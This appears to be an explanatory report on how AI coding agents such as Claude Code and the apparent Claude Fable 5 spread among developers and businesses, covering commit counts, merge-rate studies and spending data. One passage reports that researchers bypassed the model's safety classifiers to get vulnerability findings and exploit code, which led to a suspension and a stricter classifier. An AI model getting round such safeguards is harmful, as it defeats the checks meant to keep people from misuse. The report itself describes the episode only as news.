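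Public code gives some idea of when other people noticed. Programmers save their work in commits, which record sets of changes. Claude Code normally names Claude as a co-author of its commits, so anyone can search GitHub for them. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, found 7.8 million of these commits up to January 2026 and dated each author's first one. The monthly averages below are calculated from their counts.

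| Period | People signing their first Claude commit | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 11,894 | 4,000 |
| July to September 2025 | 46,700 | 15,600 |
| October to December 2025 | 73,151 | 24,400 |
| January 2026 | 52,215 | 52,200 |

The monthly number of newcomers grew by about 16 percent a month between the middle of the third quarter and the middle of the fourth, then by about 46 percent a month from then to January. Steady exponential growth would therefore not explain the winter increase, even though Cherny says use inside Anthropic had been rising that way for months.

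Claude's share of all public commits points to the same period. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) gives 180,000 signed commits out of 27.7 million, or 0.7 percent, for the week of 29 September. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the share at 4 percent on 5 February. According to Amplifying, a site that collects figures on Claude Code, the share had doubled in a month. By the week of 16 March it was 4.5 percent. The share therefore grew fastest in January, six to ten weeks after the release of Opus 4.5.

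SemiAnalysis forecast a share of more than 20 percent by the end of 2026. To get there from 4 percent, the share would have to grow by about 16 percent a month. It grew by roughly 10 percent a month between early February and mid-March, although that estimate compares rounded figures from two separate counts.

The 4 percent is also a poor measure of Claude Code's share of programming. It leaves out commits without the signature and all private code, where companies do most of their work. It may also overcount, because about a fifth of the signed commits that Quispe and Xu collected had no identifiable author, and most of those came from bots or were by-products of merging. Commits also vary in size, since one can change a single line or a thousand. The figure doesn't show Claude Code's lead over its rivals, because many other tools leave no signature.

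Total public commits rose from 27.7 million to 57.8 million between the two weeks that Conffab compares. Signed Claude commits made up only about 8 percent of the increase. Unsigned AI code may account for much of the rest, but nobody can tell from the signatures.

### Why users noticed late

Lambert suspected that "a small product change" had led to a large gain, real or perceived. This is plausible, because Anthropic was publishing about one version a day in September, and at that pace it would have published about 40 between the release of Opus 4.5 and the start of January. However, nobody has identified such a change, and Anthropic's known improvement to plan mode came out on the same day as the model.

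METR (2026) produced some evidence against the idea in February. It measured the longest tasks that Opus 4.5 could complete in Claude Code and in METR's own plain scaffolds, one of which lets the model act, look at the result and act again. The model did no better in Claude Code. If an update had greatly raised what the model could do alone, this test would probably have shown it. The test could not show whether Claude Code had become more pleasant to work with, because no person took part.

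The lower price explains the size of the change better than its timing. The Decoder reported that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds when it released Opus 4.5, to $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $25 per million tokens it writes. Anthropic also announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that it was ending special limits on Opus in Claude Code. Subscribers to the more expensive plans could then use about as much Opus as they had previously used Sonnet. These changes applied from the first day, so they can't explain a delay of weeks, but they do explain why people who started using the model in January could use it all day.

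The holidays fit the timing well. *November Inflection* argues that the Christmas break gave people a couple of weeks to try tools they had been too busy for, and Cherny thought many had discovered Opus 4.5 then. If so, competing agents should have gained users too. *How Codex is built* (Gergely, 2026) reported in February that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had risen fivefold since the start of January, which no update to Claude Code could have caused. But OpenAI had also improved its models and launched a desktop version of Codex in early February, so the holidays don't explain all of that growth either.

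Growth continued after people went back to work, which suggests that they were telling their colleagues. According to the Lenny's Podcast episode *Head of Claude Code*, daily users doubled in a single month that winter, and Anthropic said business subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, started late for reasons unrelated to the software. Friends told him at the end of November that something had changed, but when he interviewed Cherny in February, he had been using Claude Code for only three weeks and could not believe he had waited so long.

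Existing users also needed time to hand over larger jobs. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a person interrupted it. Among the longest 0.1% of these stretches, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The Decoder notes that the rise was steady across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic concluded in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that existing models could handle more independence than their users gave them. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so the increase reflects only the most ambitious users. The increase also fits the Cursor study, in which developers took four to six weeks to give better models more complex work.

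According to Latent Space, the agent's longest stretches of work got shorter in January and February, when the number of users suddenly doubled, and recovered with Opus 4.6. The new users probably gave the agent smaller jobs.

Even Cherny had trouble keeping up, and said that his brain was sometimes still stuck six months in the past. While hunting a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory, he studied a record of the memory by hand. A colleague asked Claude Code, which wrote itself a tool to analyse the record and found the leak before he did.

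No experiment separates these causes. The evidence fits an account in which the model and its price made the change worthwhile, the holidays gave people time to discover this, and word of mouth and practice spread it through January. A product update may have helped, but the figures can be explained without one.

The change reached some kinds of work much sooner than others. In May 2026 Cherny asked a couple of hundred founders from Y Combinator's latest group whether Claude Code wrote all their code, and half raised their hands. He told Platformer that coding was "solved" only for the fairly simple projects he works on, and that the model still made mistakes in the large, old codebases of customers such as NASA. Companies also have to reorganise around a new tool. He compared this to the adoption of tractors, which took about 70 years to outnumber horses on American farms, though he expects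 AI to spread much faster.

### Programmers and unfamiliar languages

Quispe and Xu collected the commits to study whether an agent lets programmers work in languages they don't normally use. Older assistants suggest code that the user has to read and correct, so they help mainly in languages the user already knows. With an agent, the user only has to describe the job and check the result.

In their model, a programmer takes on work in an unfamiliar language only if the result is worth more than the time it takes. Suppose a small iPhone app is worth ten hours of a Python programmer's time but would take 40 hours to write in Swift. The programmer won't write it without an agent, but will if an agent cuts the time to six hours of instructing and checking. The agent changes the decision only for apps worth between six and 40 hours. An app worth three hours still goes unwritten, and one worth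 50 would have been written anyway.

To test this, the study reconstructed the public work of 5,346 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 57 million changed files, and identified each file's language. It compared developers who first signed a Claude commit between April and September 2025 with those who did so between October 2025 and January 2026, using only the period before the later group started. Later adopters are a sensible comparison group because they are probably more like early adopters than people who never adopted are.

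Before adoption, the early group worked in an average of 0.9 languages a month, counting months with no public work as zero. The average rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption, was still 1.2 above its old level a month later and 0.7 above it after two months, then fell back towards that level within the year. In the adoption month, developers also started 1.2 languages that were new to their record, on top of the usual 0.3. Those who had worked in few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had worked in many, as the model predicts.

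Part of this rise was bound to happen, because the commit that marks a developer's adoption has to be in some language. Quispe and Xu therefore excluded the languages in each developer's first Claude commit from every month's count, and the rise was still 1.6. When they instead removed every signed Claude commit, it was 1.7. This second check is limited, because developers can commit Claude's work without the signature. Developers also made about 35 more commits than usual in the adoption month, and more work tends to involve more languages.

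The larger difficulty is that people choose when to start using Claude Code. A programmer may install it because they have already decided to write an app in Swift, in which case the project led them to the agent. Quispe and Xu therefore call their results associations. The fading effect would fit this explanation, since a developer might finish the project and go back to familiar languages. It also resembles what He and colleagues found among new Cursor users, whose speed gain was gone after two months. The sample includes only people with at least five signed commits, so it leaves out those who tried Claude Code once and gave up.

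Quispe worked on the study as a research associate at Microsoft and GitHub, and Xu works at GitHub, which sells a rival to Claude Code, so they had no obvious reason to favor it. Everyone in their early group had adopted Claude Code before Opus 4.5 came out, so it was changing what some programmers took on months before the winter when it became famous.

### What an outside startup would lack

A startup could copy the basic design of Claude Code, since much plainer scaffolds did about as well with Opus 4.5. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Lovable tested the model before its release, so early access was not limited to Anthropic's staff.

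Anthropic's advantage was more that it could wait for a better model. Cherny worked on the tool alone until a second engineer joined in November 2024, and the team had only about ten engineers by the following July. Anthropic paid their salaries from its model sales, so Claude Code did not have to earn money when it was writing only a tenth of Cherny's code. Kite had many users but shut down before a suitable model was available.

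Anthropic could also test Claude Code on its own engineers. By September 2025, more than 80 percent of those who wrote code used it daily, and each change reached them within hours. Pull requests per engineer rose 67 percent while the engineering staff doubled, so the total more than tripled. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool. Even so, it had an advantage over startups, which would have to rely on paying customers with less patience for a tool that only partly works.

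The model's price is a larger obstacle. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it could lower the price and raise its subscribers' limits on the same day. A startup has to pay whatever the model's developer charges, and may also be competing with that developer, as Anysphere was.

Anthropic can also shape the model it is waiting for. Cherny said that the company wanted to build a coding product partly because that would help it build better coding models. An outside company can report a model's failures to the developer, but it does not decide what the next model learns.

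Anthropic used the same advantages to reach people who don't program. Some of them had struggled through the terminal to use Claude Code for tasks such as monitoring tomato plants or recovering wedding photos from a damaged disk. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which puts the same agent in an ordinary desktop window and runs it in a virtual machine, where it can do less damage. Four engineers built it in about ten days, and Claude Code wrote most of the code.

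## Claude Fable 5: what happened when a much stronger model reached ready-made tools

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 into coding tools that people already had. Three days later a US government order led Anthropic to switch it off, and it came back on 1 July. The programmers and their projects stayed the same, so a researcher could compare what people finished with the model and without it. This is closer to a clean test than the release of Opus 4.5, which many Claude Code users took weeks to notice. A price cut and the Christmas holidays came at about the same time as that release, so it is hard to tell how much difference the model itself made.

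### Two months of restricted access, then general release

Anthropic had a model of this strength by April 2026. Such models, which it calls "Mythos-class", are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. At first only a small group of security teams and makers of critical software could use one, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most of the public waited about two months for access, however well prepared their software was. The hypothetical example of the adoption lag did not include this delay.

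Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains how the company then made the model safe enough to sell. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and said they flagged requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

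Opus 4.8 was only 12 days old at the time, but Fable 5 was much stronger. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding tasks from real software projects, Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent and Fable 5 solved 80.0 percent. The payments company Stripe, which had early access, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

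Fable 5 appeared on launch day in the existing products Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, and DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also lists the legal product Harvey. Cursor had already scored it at 72.9 percent on CursorBench, eight points above the previous best. Amazon's and Google's cloud customers could use it the same day, according to AWS (2026) and Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*. For users of these tools, the building stage of the lag had shrunk to hours.

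Companies still had to approve Fable 5 before they could use it. Anthropic required that everything customers sent to the model, and everything it wrote back, be kept for 30 days so that Anthropic could look for misuse. In Copilot, every other Claude model ran under an agreement to keep nothing. GitHub (2026) therefore left Fable 5 off by default for companies, and an administrator had to accept the 30-day rule before anyone there could select the model. A company whose lawyers had approved Copilot because Anthropic stored nothing now had a new policy to review. Cursor's *Claude Fable 5* told users that they also had to accept the terms first, and Cursor's *Claude Fable 5.1* explains that customers who used privacy mode had to give their approval again for that version. The hypothetical example's estimate of zero weeks for approval was therefore too low for Fable 5.

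Price was another obstacle. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Anthropic included it in most paid subscriptions until 22 June and planned to charge extra after that, because it did not know whether it had enough computing power. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, advised customers to keep the model for their most challenging work. One user on Cursor's forum said that fixing a tiny bug with Fable 5 took about three minutes and cost $1.72, and put the price of the same kind of job with Cursor's own Composer 2.5 at 13 cents.

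### Nineteen days without it

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

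The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed the classifiers and got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weaknesses were minor and that other models on sale could find them too. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so most of the public account of the dispute comes from Anthropic.

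Anthropic then trained a stricter classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model was back on sale the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so the restored product was slightly less useful to programmers.

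The tools handled the withdrawal as quickly as the launch. GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot on 12 June. Cognition's *Update on Claude Fable 5 in Devin* (2026) records that Devin lost the model that day and regained it on 1 July. Devin's most capable mode, Ultra, moved to the strongest model still available, so its customers did not have to choose a replacement. Access returned less evenly. Some Cursor users could not find Fable 5 in their menu at first, judging by the forum thread *Will Fable 5 be returning in Cursor?*, and customers of the big cloud services had to wait a little longer.

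### The same people with and without the model

It is hard to measure what a new model adds to real work because people choose which model to use for each job. They may save their hardest jobs for the strongest model, which then looks worse than it is. Yining Hua, a researcher at Harvard, shows that a simple count can mislead. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, users merged 91.7 percent of the Claude Code pull requests that named Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and 89.2 percent of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared the two models only within the same developer's work on the same project, the gap fell to 0.9 points, small enough to be chance.

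The suspension removed much of this difficulty, because no user had chosen it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated it as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher would in a trial. Claude Code's signature on its commits names the model, and some developers leave that line in their public pull request descriptions. Hua used it to find 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who had named Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and had never named Fable 5.

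| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of the group's Claude pull requests that named Fable 5 | Share of all the group's pull requests merged within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June | not yet released | | 92.7% |
| 9 to 12 June | available | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| 15 to 30 June | suspended | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| 2 to 15 July | available | 26.9% | 90.5% |

Use of the model swung enormously, but the merge rate hardly changed. These raw rates could still hide an effect if something else changed at the same time, such as a holiday. To account for this, Hua used difference-in-differences, the method Sarkar used to study Cursor's agent, and subtracted the other developers' change in merge rate from that of the Fable 5 users. The method assumes that without the suspension, both groups' merge rates would have changed by the same amount.

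Written out, Hua's calculation splits each result into parts:

merged = developer + day + b0 × (before release) + b1 × (first access) + b3 × (second access) + chance

"Merged" is 1 if someone merged the pull request within seven days and 0 otherwise. The developer term accounts for some people merging more of their work than others, and the day term accounts for changes that affected everyone. The three b terms apply only to the Fable 5 group, and each compares one period with the suspension. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of b1 and b3.

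That effect was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -1.4 to +4.3, so Fable 5 may have slightly lowered the merge rate or raised it by up to about 4 points. The b0 term serves as a check because it compares two periods in which nobody in the group had Fable 5. It was -2.6 points, which is also within the range of chance but nearly twice the model's estimated effect in magnitude.

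The share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was 54 points higher, on average, in the two periods with access than in the suspension. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 converts the estimate for having access to the model into one for using it, which is about 2.7 points (Hua worked from unrounded figures), with an interval from -2.6 to +8.0.

Hua then looked at ordinary upgrades in the same way, comparing each developer's pull requests in the week before a release with those in the week after. The main analysis covered five upgrades, 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The table also includes the suspension result for comparison.

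| Change of model | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, in points | Developers | Change in merge rate, in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | 115 | -4.1 (-9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | 113 | -0.1 (-1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | 404 | -0.8 (-2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | 458 | -1.7 (-5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | 118 | -3.5 (-7.8 to +0.9) |
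| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 10.8 | 297 | +1.4 (-1.4 to +4.3) |

Together, the five upgrades changed the merge rate by -0.9 points, with an interval from -1.9 to +0.2. The upgrade with the biggest benchmark gain had one of the biggest falls in merging. Part of the fall after Opus 4.7 may be due to a fault in Claude Code that week, unrelated to the model. Developers who did not switch also merged slightly less after most of these releases. The upgrades are weaker evidence than the suspension in that developers chose to switch, but the groups are larger and the intervals narrower.

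### How much the merge rate can show

The merge rate had very little room to rise. In the week before each upgrade, the developers who later switched merged 94.5 percent of their pull requests within seven days, and 84 percent of them merged every one, so a better model could raise the rate only for the rest. In the suspension study, the group merged 91.8 percent without Fable 5, which left 8.2 points. A gain of 2.7 points would mean that a third of the failures had disappeared. The interval for actual use runs from -2.6 to +8.0 points, so Hua's estimates are too imprecise to distinguish slight harm from the end of nearly all failures.

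Hua also checked the share of pull requests merged within an hour, which had more room to change because it was only about three quarters. That share did not change either, though in the suspension study the interval extended nearly 6 percentage points each way.

Developers in this data mostly decided for themselves whether to merge their pull requests. Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests and found that the author had merged 95 percent of them, while 90 percent had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but it is weak evidence of the code's quality. If Fable 5 wrote code that a strict reviewer would have liked better, this study would have missed it. Hua also checked other signs of code quality. After the upgrades, the share of pull requests that failed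 an automated check changed by only 0.3 percentage points. Developers reversed changes only 17 times among 5,878 merges in the Fable 5 group, which is too few to compare models.

The sample also covers only a small part of Claude Code's work. Hua checked 1,219 merged pull requests that Claude had helped write, and only 1 percent named the model in the description. Pull requests that named it were merged about as often as others from Claude Code, which is reassuring. But during the suspension, only 84 of the 253 active developers opened any pull request with a Claude signature, and these made up about 7 percent of the group's work. Nobody can tell who or what wrote the rest, and some developers may have given their harder jobs to another company's agent until Fable 5 came back. Hua repeated the analysis on every pull request the group opened, with or without a signature, and got +0.5 points.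 Fable 5's name appeared on only 14 percent of these in June and 2 percent in July, so any real effect would be heavily diluted.

Hua also picked only people who had finished something with Fable 5 within three days of its release. This left out anyone who tried the model and got nothing worth proposing, which probably makes the model look better in June than it was. These people were at their most enthusiastic, too, so some fall from 82.3 percent was bound to follow.

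The later 26.9 percent understates Fable 5's share, because a third of the group's Claude pull requests in July carried a signature without a model name. Most of those came from one developer who had customised the text. Fable 5 accounted for about 41 percent of the pull requests that named a model. That is half the June figure, because subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, the stricter classifier interrupted more routine work, and Anthropic had released the cheaper Sonnet 5 on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also mentions complaints, days after the return, that the model had got worse.

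The most serious gap is the work that never became a pull request. If Opus 4.8 fails at a job, the developer may give up without opening one, which leaves the merge rate unchanged. If Fable 5 then succeeds, the developer opens one more pull request and merges it. That gain would appear as more merged work each week, which Hua could measure only for the upgrades. Developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from -4.9 to +10.2 percent. Hua's title says that the better models did not get more work done, but the interval includes gains of up to 10.2 percent, which any employer would want. A count of pull requests also ignores their size, so Stripe's two months of work in a day might count as one.

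However, losing Fable 5 did not visibly slow the developers down. The 297 developers and a few others on Hua's list opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

### Work that was already easy enough

Hua's main explanation, which fits the high merge rates, is that developers mostly hand over jobs the older model can already do. Hua also cites an Anthropic survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who tended to give Claude tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes would do little harm. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Developers also didn't attempt more ambitious work after an upgrade. Their pull request descriptions did not get longer, and the share of new features stayed about the same.

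Even Fable 5's admirers describe its advantage as narrow. An Anthropic customer story about Cursor's testing presents the model as ready for the "hardest 1% of problems". The typical developer in Hua's group opened 34 pull requests in the two weeks before the release. If 1% of pull requests needed Fable 5, that developer would need it about once every six weeks. The suspension lasted less than three weeks.

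The same evidence could also mean that developers had harder jobs to give but had not yet learned to give them. At companies using Cursor, people took four to six weeks after a better model came out to start delegating more complex work. Hua's group had Fable 5 for three days and then for two weeks, and the upgrade study looked at only one week after each release, so both ended before that change would have been expected. If developers were still learning, the gain would arrive later, whereas if the jobs are simply easy, stronger models will keep adding little to this kind of work. A follow-up of the same developers three months after a release could tell these explanations apart, provided no newer model had come out by then, which would have been unusual in 2026.

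Hua also suspects the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro counts a task as solved when the code passes the tests from the original repair, but a working programmer also has to understand vague requests and revise code after comments. The classifiers may have narrowed the gap too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8, the model it was supposed to replace, by only 1.6 points, largely because one run in five fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Developers who chose Fable 5 also sometimes got answers from Opus 4.8.

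### Merali's experiment on office tasks

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Merali, an economist at Yale, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them tasks typical of their jobs, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Each person was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of 13 models of different ages. The average task took about 26 minutes and paid $15, or $30 if an expert gave the result a high grade. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by about 8 percent, or roughly two minutes a task. Merali attributes 56 percent of the gain to greater computing power in training and the rest to better methods.

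The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. An 8 percent cut in time lets a person do about 8.7 percent more in the same hours. Anthropic upgraded Opus five times in ten months, from 4.5 to 5.5, so Merali's rate would imply about 1.4 percent more work from each upgrade. Hua's estimate for weekly merged pull requests was 2.4 percent, with a margin of several points on either side, so a gain of 1.4 percent could easily go undetected in Hua's data.

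Part of the trend behind Merali's 8 percent may be the difference between having AI and having none, because the calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. People with any of the 13 models earned 81 percent more base pay per minute than people without one. For this kind of work, using AI at all mattered far more than which year's model someone used.

One of Merali's findings supports Hua's explanation. The quality of the models' output rose steadily with the computing power used to train them when they worked alone, but stayed about the same from one generation to the next when people worked with them. Merali suggests that people stop once the work is good enough. Developers who merge their own pull requests within half an hour may well be doing the same.

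AI also helped much less with tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It raised total earnings by 34 cents a minute on those tasks, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. This difference is weak evidence about Fable 5, because participants had only a text chat with few tools, and the software around the model in 2026 would have carried out many of those steps.

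### What businesses paid for

Hua's developers were early adopters, so their use of the model doesn't show how quickly ordinary companies took it up. Ramp, an expense-management company, can see what its customers spend on AI. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, covers the first month or so of business use. Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending there. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 percent of spending. By late August, two months after Fable 5's release, its share of spending on Anthropic had stalled at 11 percent, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026).

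Kharazian concludes that Fable 5 has shown the limit of what businesses will pay for better AI. Price must be a large part of why more businesses didn't adopt it, since the model cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 30-day storage rule and the classifiers also put some customers off, and Ramp's figures cannot separate these causes. The figures come from companies that use Ramp to manage their token spending, which Kharazian describes as slightly more technical than usual, so adoption elsewhere was probably lower.

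In Ramp's billing data for July, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's models Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 took 28.0, 8.3 and 8.0 percent of spending. The ten models listed account for only 63 percent of the total. Fable 5 had 12.7 percent of the spending on those ten, which is close to Ramp's other figure.

Customers had moved to Opus 4.8, which cost the same as Opus 4.5, within two months of its release on 28 May. Opus 5 spread even faster. Anthropic released it on 24 July, and it accounted for 3.5 percent of July's spending in just eight days. If spending was even through the month, that is about a fifth of the identifiable total for those days, well above Fable 5's share. Some of that spending surely came from people trying the model once. Still, businesses that can switch models from a menu do so quickly when the new model suits their budget.

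Waiting also cost them little. Opus 5 scored 79.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, less than a point below Fable 5. Fable 5's lead over the Opus line on that test therefore lasted about six weeks, and for 19 days of that time nobody could buy it. (Anthropic says that its lead is greatest on long, complex tasks, which one score may not capture.)

Some customers stayed on older models. In July businesses spent four times as much on Opus 4.6, from February, as on its direct successor, Opus 4.7. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* adds that some companies had begun to set a cheaper model as the default for all their staff. Frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, fell from 53 percent of tokens at their August peak to 45 percent by the time of the update. Such a default removes much of the advantage of a ready-made tool, because most people never open the menu to select the stronger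 model.

In the meantime, Anthropic extended the half-allowance offer until 19 July. After that, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, subscribers on the expensive plans could still spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models, while those on cheaper plans had to pay by use. Most individuals who wanted the strongest model in their existing tool therefore had to take out a more expensive plan or pay by use.

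### Users who stay and applications that nobody updates

OpenRouter offers hundreds of models from different developers, and its users can switch between them with almost no effort, so it is a good place to see how loyal they are. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few did not. About 40 percent of the people who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later, after Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5.

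Aubakirova and colleagues compare this to Cinderella's slipper. Users keep trying new models on a job that none has been able to do, and when one finally fits, they build their systems around it and stay. The pattern is real, but the explanation is a hypothesis, because OpenRouter did not let the researchers see what people were using the models for. It would help explain both the rush to a new model and the slow spread that follows. People with an unsolved problem try Fable 5 on the first day and keep it if it works, while everyone else already has a model that fits.

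In a separate study of Chinese downloadable models, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) also found old versions in steady use after newer ones came out. They warn that their data cannot show why.

Many applications have no menu for choosing a model. A developer writes one model's name into the code, and the application calls that model until somebody changes the line. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what happens to such applications when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shuts down an old model, after which requests to it normally fail. Kim searched GitHub for changes that moved software off a retired model and compared each change's date with that of the company's official notice.

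An estimated 82 percent of these moves came after the shutdown. The typical move came 39 days after it, and 158 days after the developer announced the date. The work was small, with a median of 14 added lines in two files. In 94 percent of cases the programmer had to edit the program's own code, because the model's name was not in a settings file. Popular projects were no quicker than obscure ones, and projects that had been through one shutdown were just as likely to be late for the next.

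The 82 percent overstates how many applications broke. Two people read a sample of the changes and classed 40 percent of the late ones as emergency repairs and 45 percent as planned changes with no sign of a fault. Some of the software was probably not in use. The sample also consists of public projects, many presumably run by one person in spare time. A business with paying customers would notice a failure sooner.

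Longer notice helped a great deal. Developers who depended on OpenAI's Assistants API, a toolkit for building agents, had a year's warning, and only about one in seven moved late. For three older Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 86 and 98 percent moved late. The application's design affected only how much work the move took. Software that just sent prompts needed a median of six new lines of code, compared with nearly 700 for software built on a specially trained model. Harvey escaped that burden when it gave up its custom model.

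Kim's projects were switching models because they had to. An owner who takes more than a month to replace a model that no longer works is unlikely to adopt a stronger one in the week it comes out. For Cursor, Copilot and Devin, company staff did that work for all customers at once, on the day Claude Fable 5 was released and again on the day it was withdrawn.

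## The dispute over whether a sudden jump would reach users at once

Claude Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Cursor, Stripe and others tried it before its public release. A future jump might be several times larger than that and come without warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a strong enough agent to fit into a company almost as easily as a new employee, in which case most of the software built to prepare for it would hardly matter. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to change slowly, however good the model is. Companies that build early are betting on a third outcome, in which their existing customers get the new model through their products.

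### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay in his series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that GPT-4 was capable enough for a good part of office work but had obvious handicaps. It had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and had no information about the company it was helping. He called removing such handicaps "unhobbling" and expected most of it to happen within a few years. A model would read a company's documents and messages, as a new employee does in the first month. It would operate a computer as a person does, joining video calls and using ordinary programs, and it would think for much longer. He estimated that people think at 100 tokens a minute, which makes a million tokens about four weeks of full-time work. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens.

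Aschenbrenner called the result a "drop-in remote worker". Until it arrives, companies have to rearrange their work and build software to get much out of AI, a chore he called "schlep". The remote worker would need far less of this because it could take over a job designed for a person. He thought it might well arrive before companies had finished integrating the weaker models. In that case he expected the economic value of AI to rise abruptly, which he compared to a sonic boom.

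Suppose a company needs three years of tedious integration to get ten hours of useful work a week per employee out of today's models. After 18 months, when the company is getting about five hours, an AI remote worker arrives, and a few months later it does 40 hours a week. The company never finishes the original project, and whatever it bought to help with that project loses most of its value. On this view, a company that builds its product before the models are ready is mostly selling help with integration.

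Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that companies would adopt human-level AI quickly. He thought companies use AI so little because the models are not good enough, and he called the common explanation that technology always spreads slowly "cope", meaning an excuse. He quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected human-level AI to join the economy straight away, as skilled immigrants do. Patel thought AI would be even easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. An employer also risks a bad choice with every new hire, but could check an AI once and then run as many copies as it liked.

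The comparison with hiring overlooks that companies have contracts, payroll, background checks and a person to hold responsible when they hire an employee, and few have an equivalent for an agent. Being able to copy an agent is also a risk as well as an advantage, because a thousand copies can make the same mistake on the same afternoon. A security department therefore has reason to examine an agent more closely than a single employee.

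Patel's argument requires a model that can learn on the job as a person does. He gives the example of a biologist who told him at a dinner that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that anyone could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, since people are valuable because nobody has to build a training system for each small part of their job. A model that learned on the job would not need one either. Until such a model exists, someone has to teach the model each workplace's habits, and prepared companies do a lot of that teaching, as StackBlitz did when it taught Bolt to use its customers' own buttons and typefaces.

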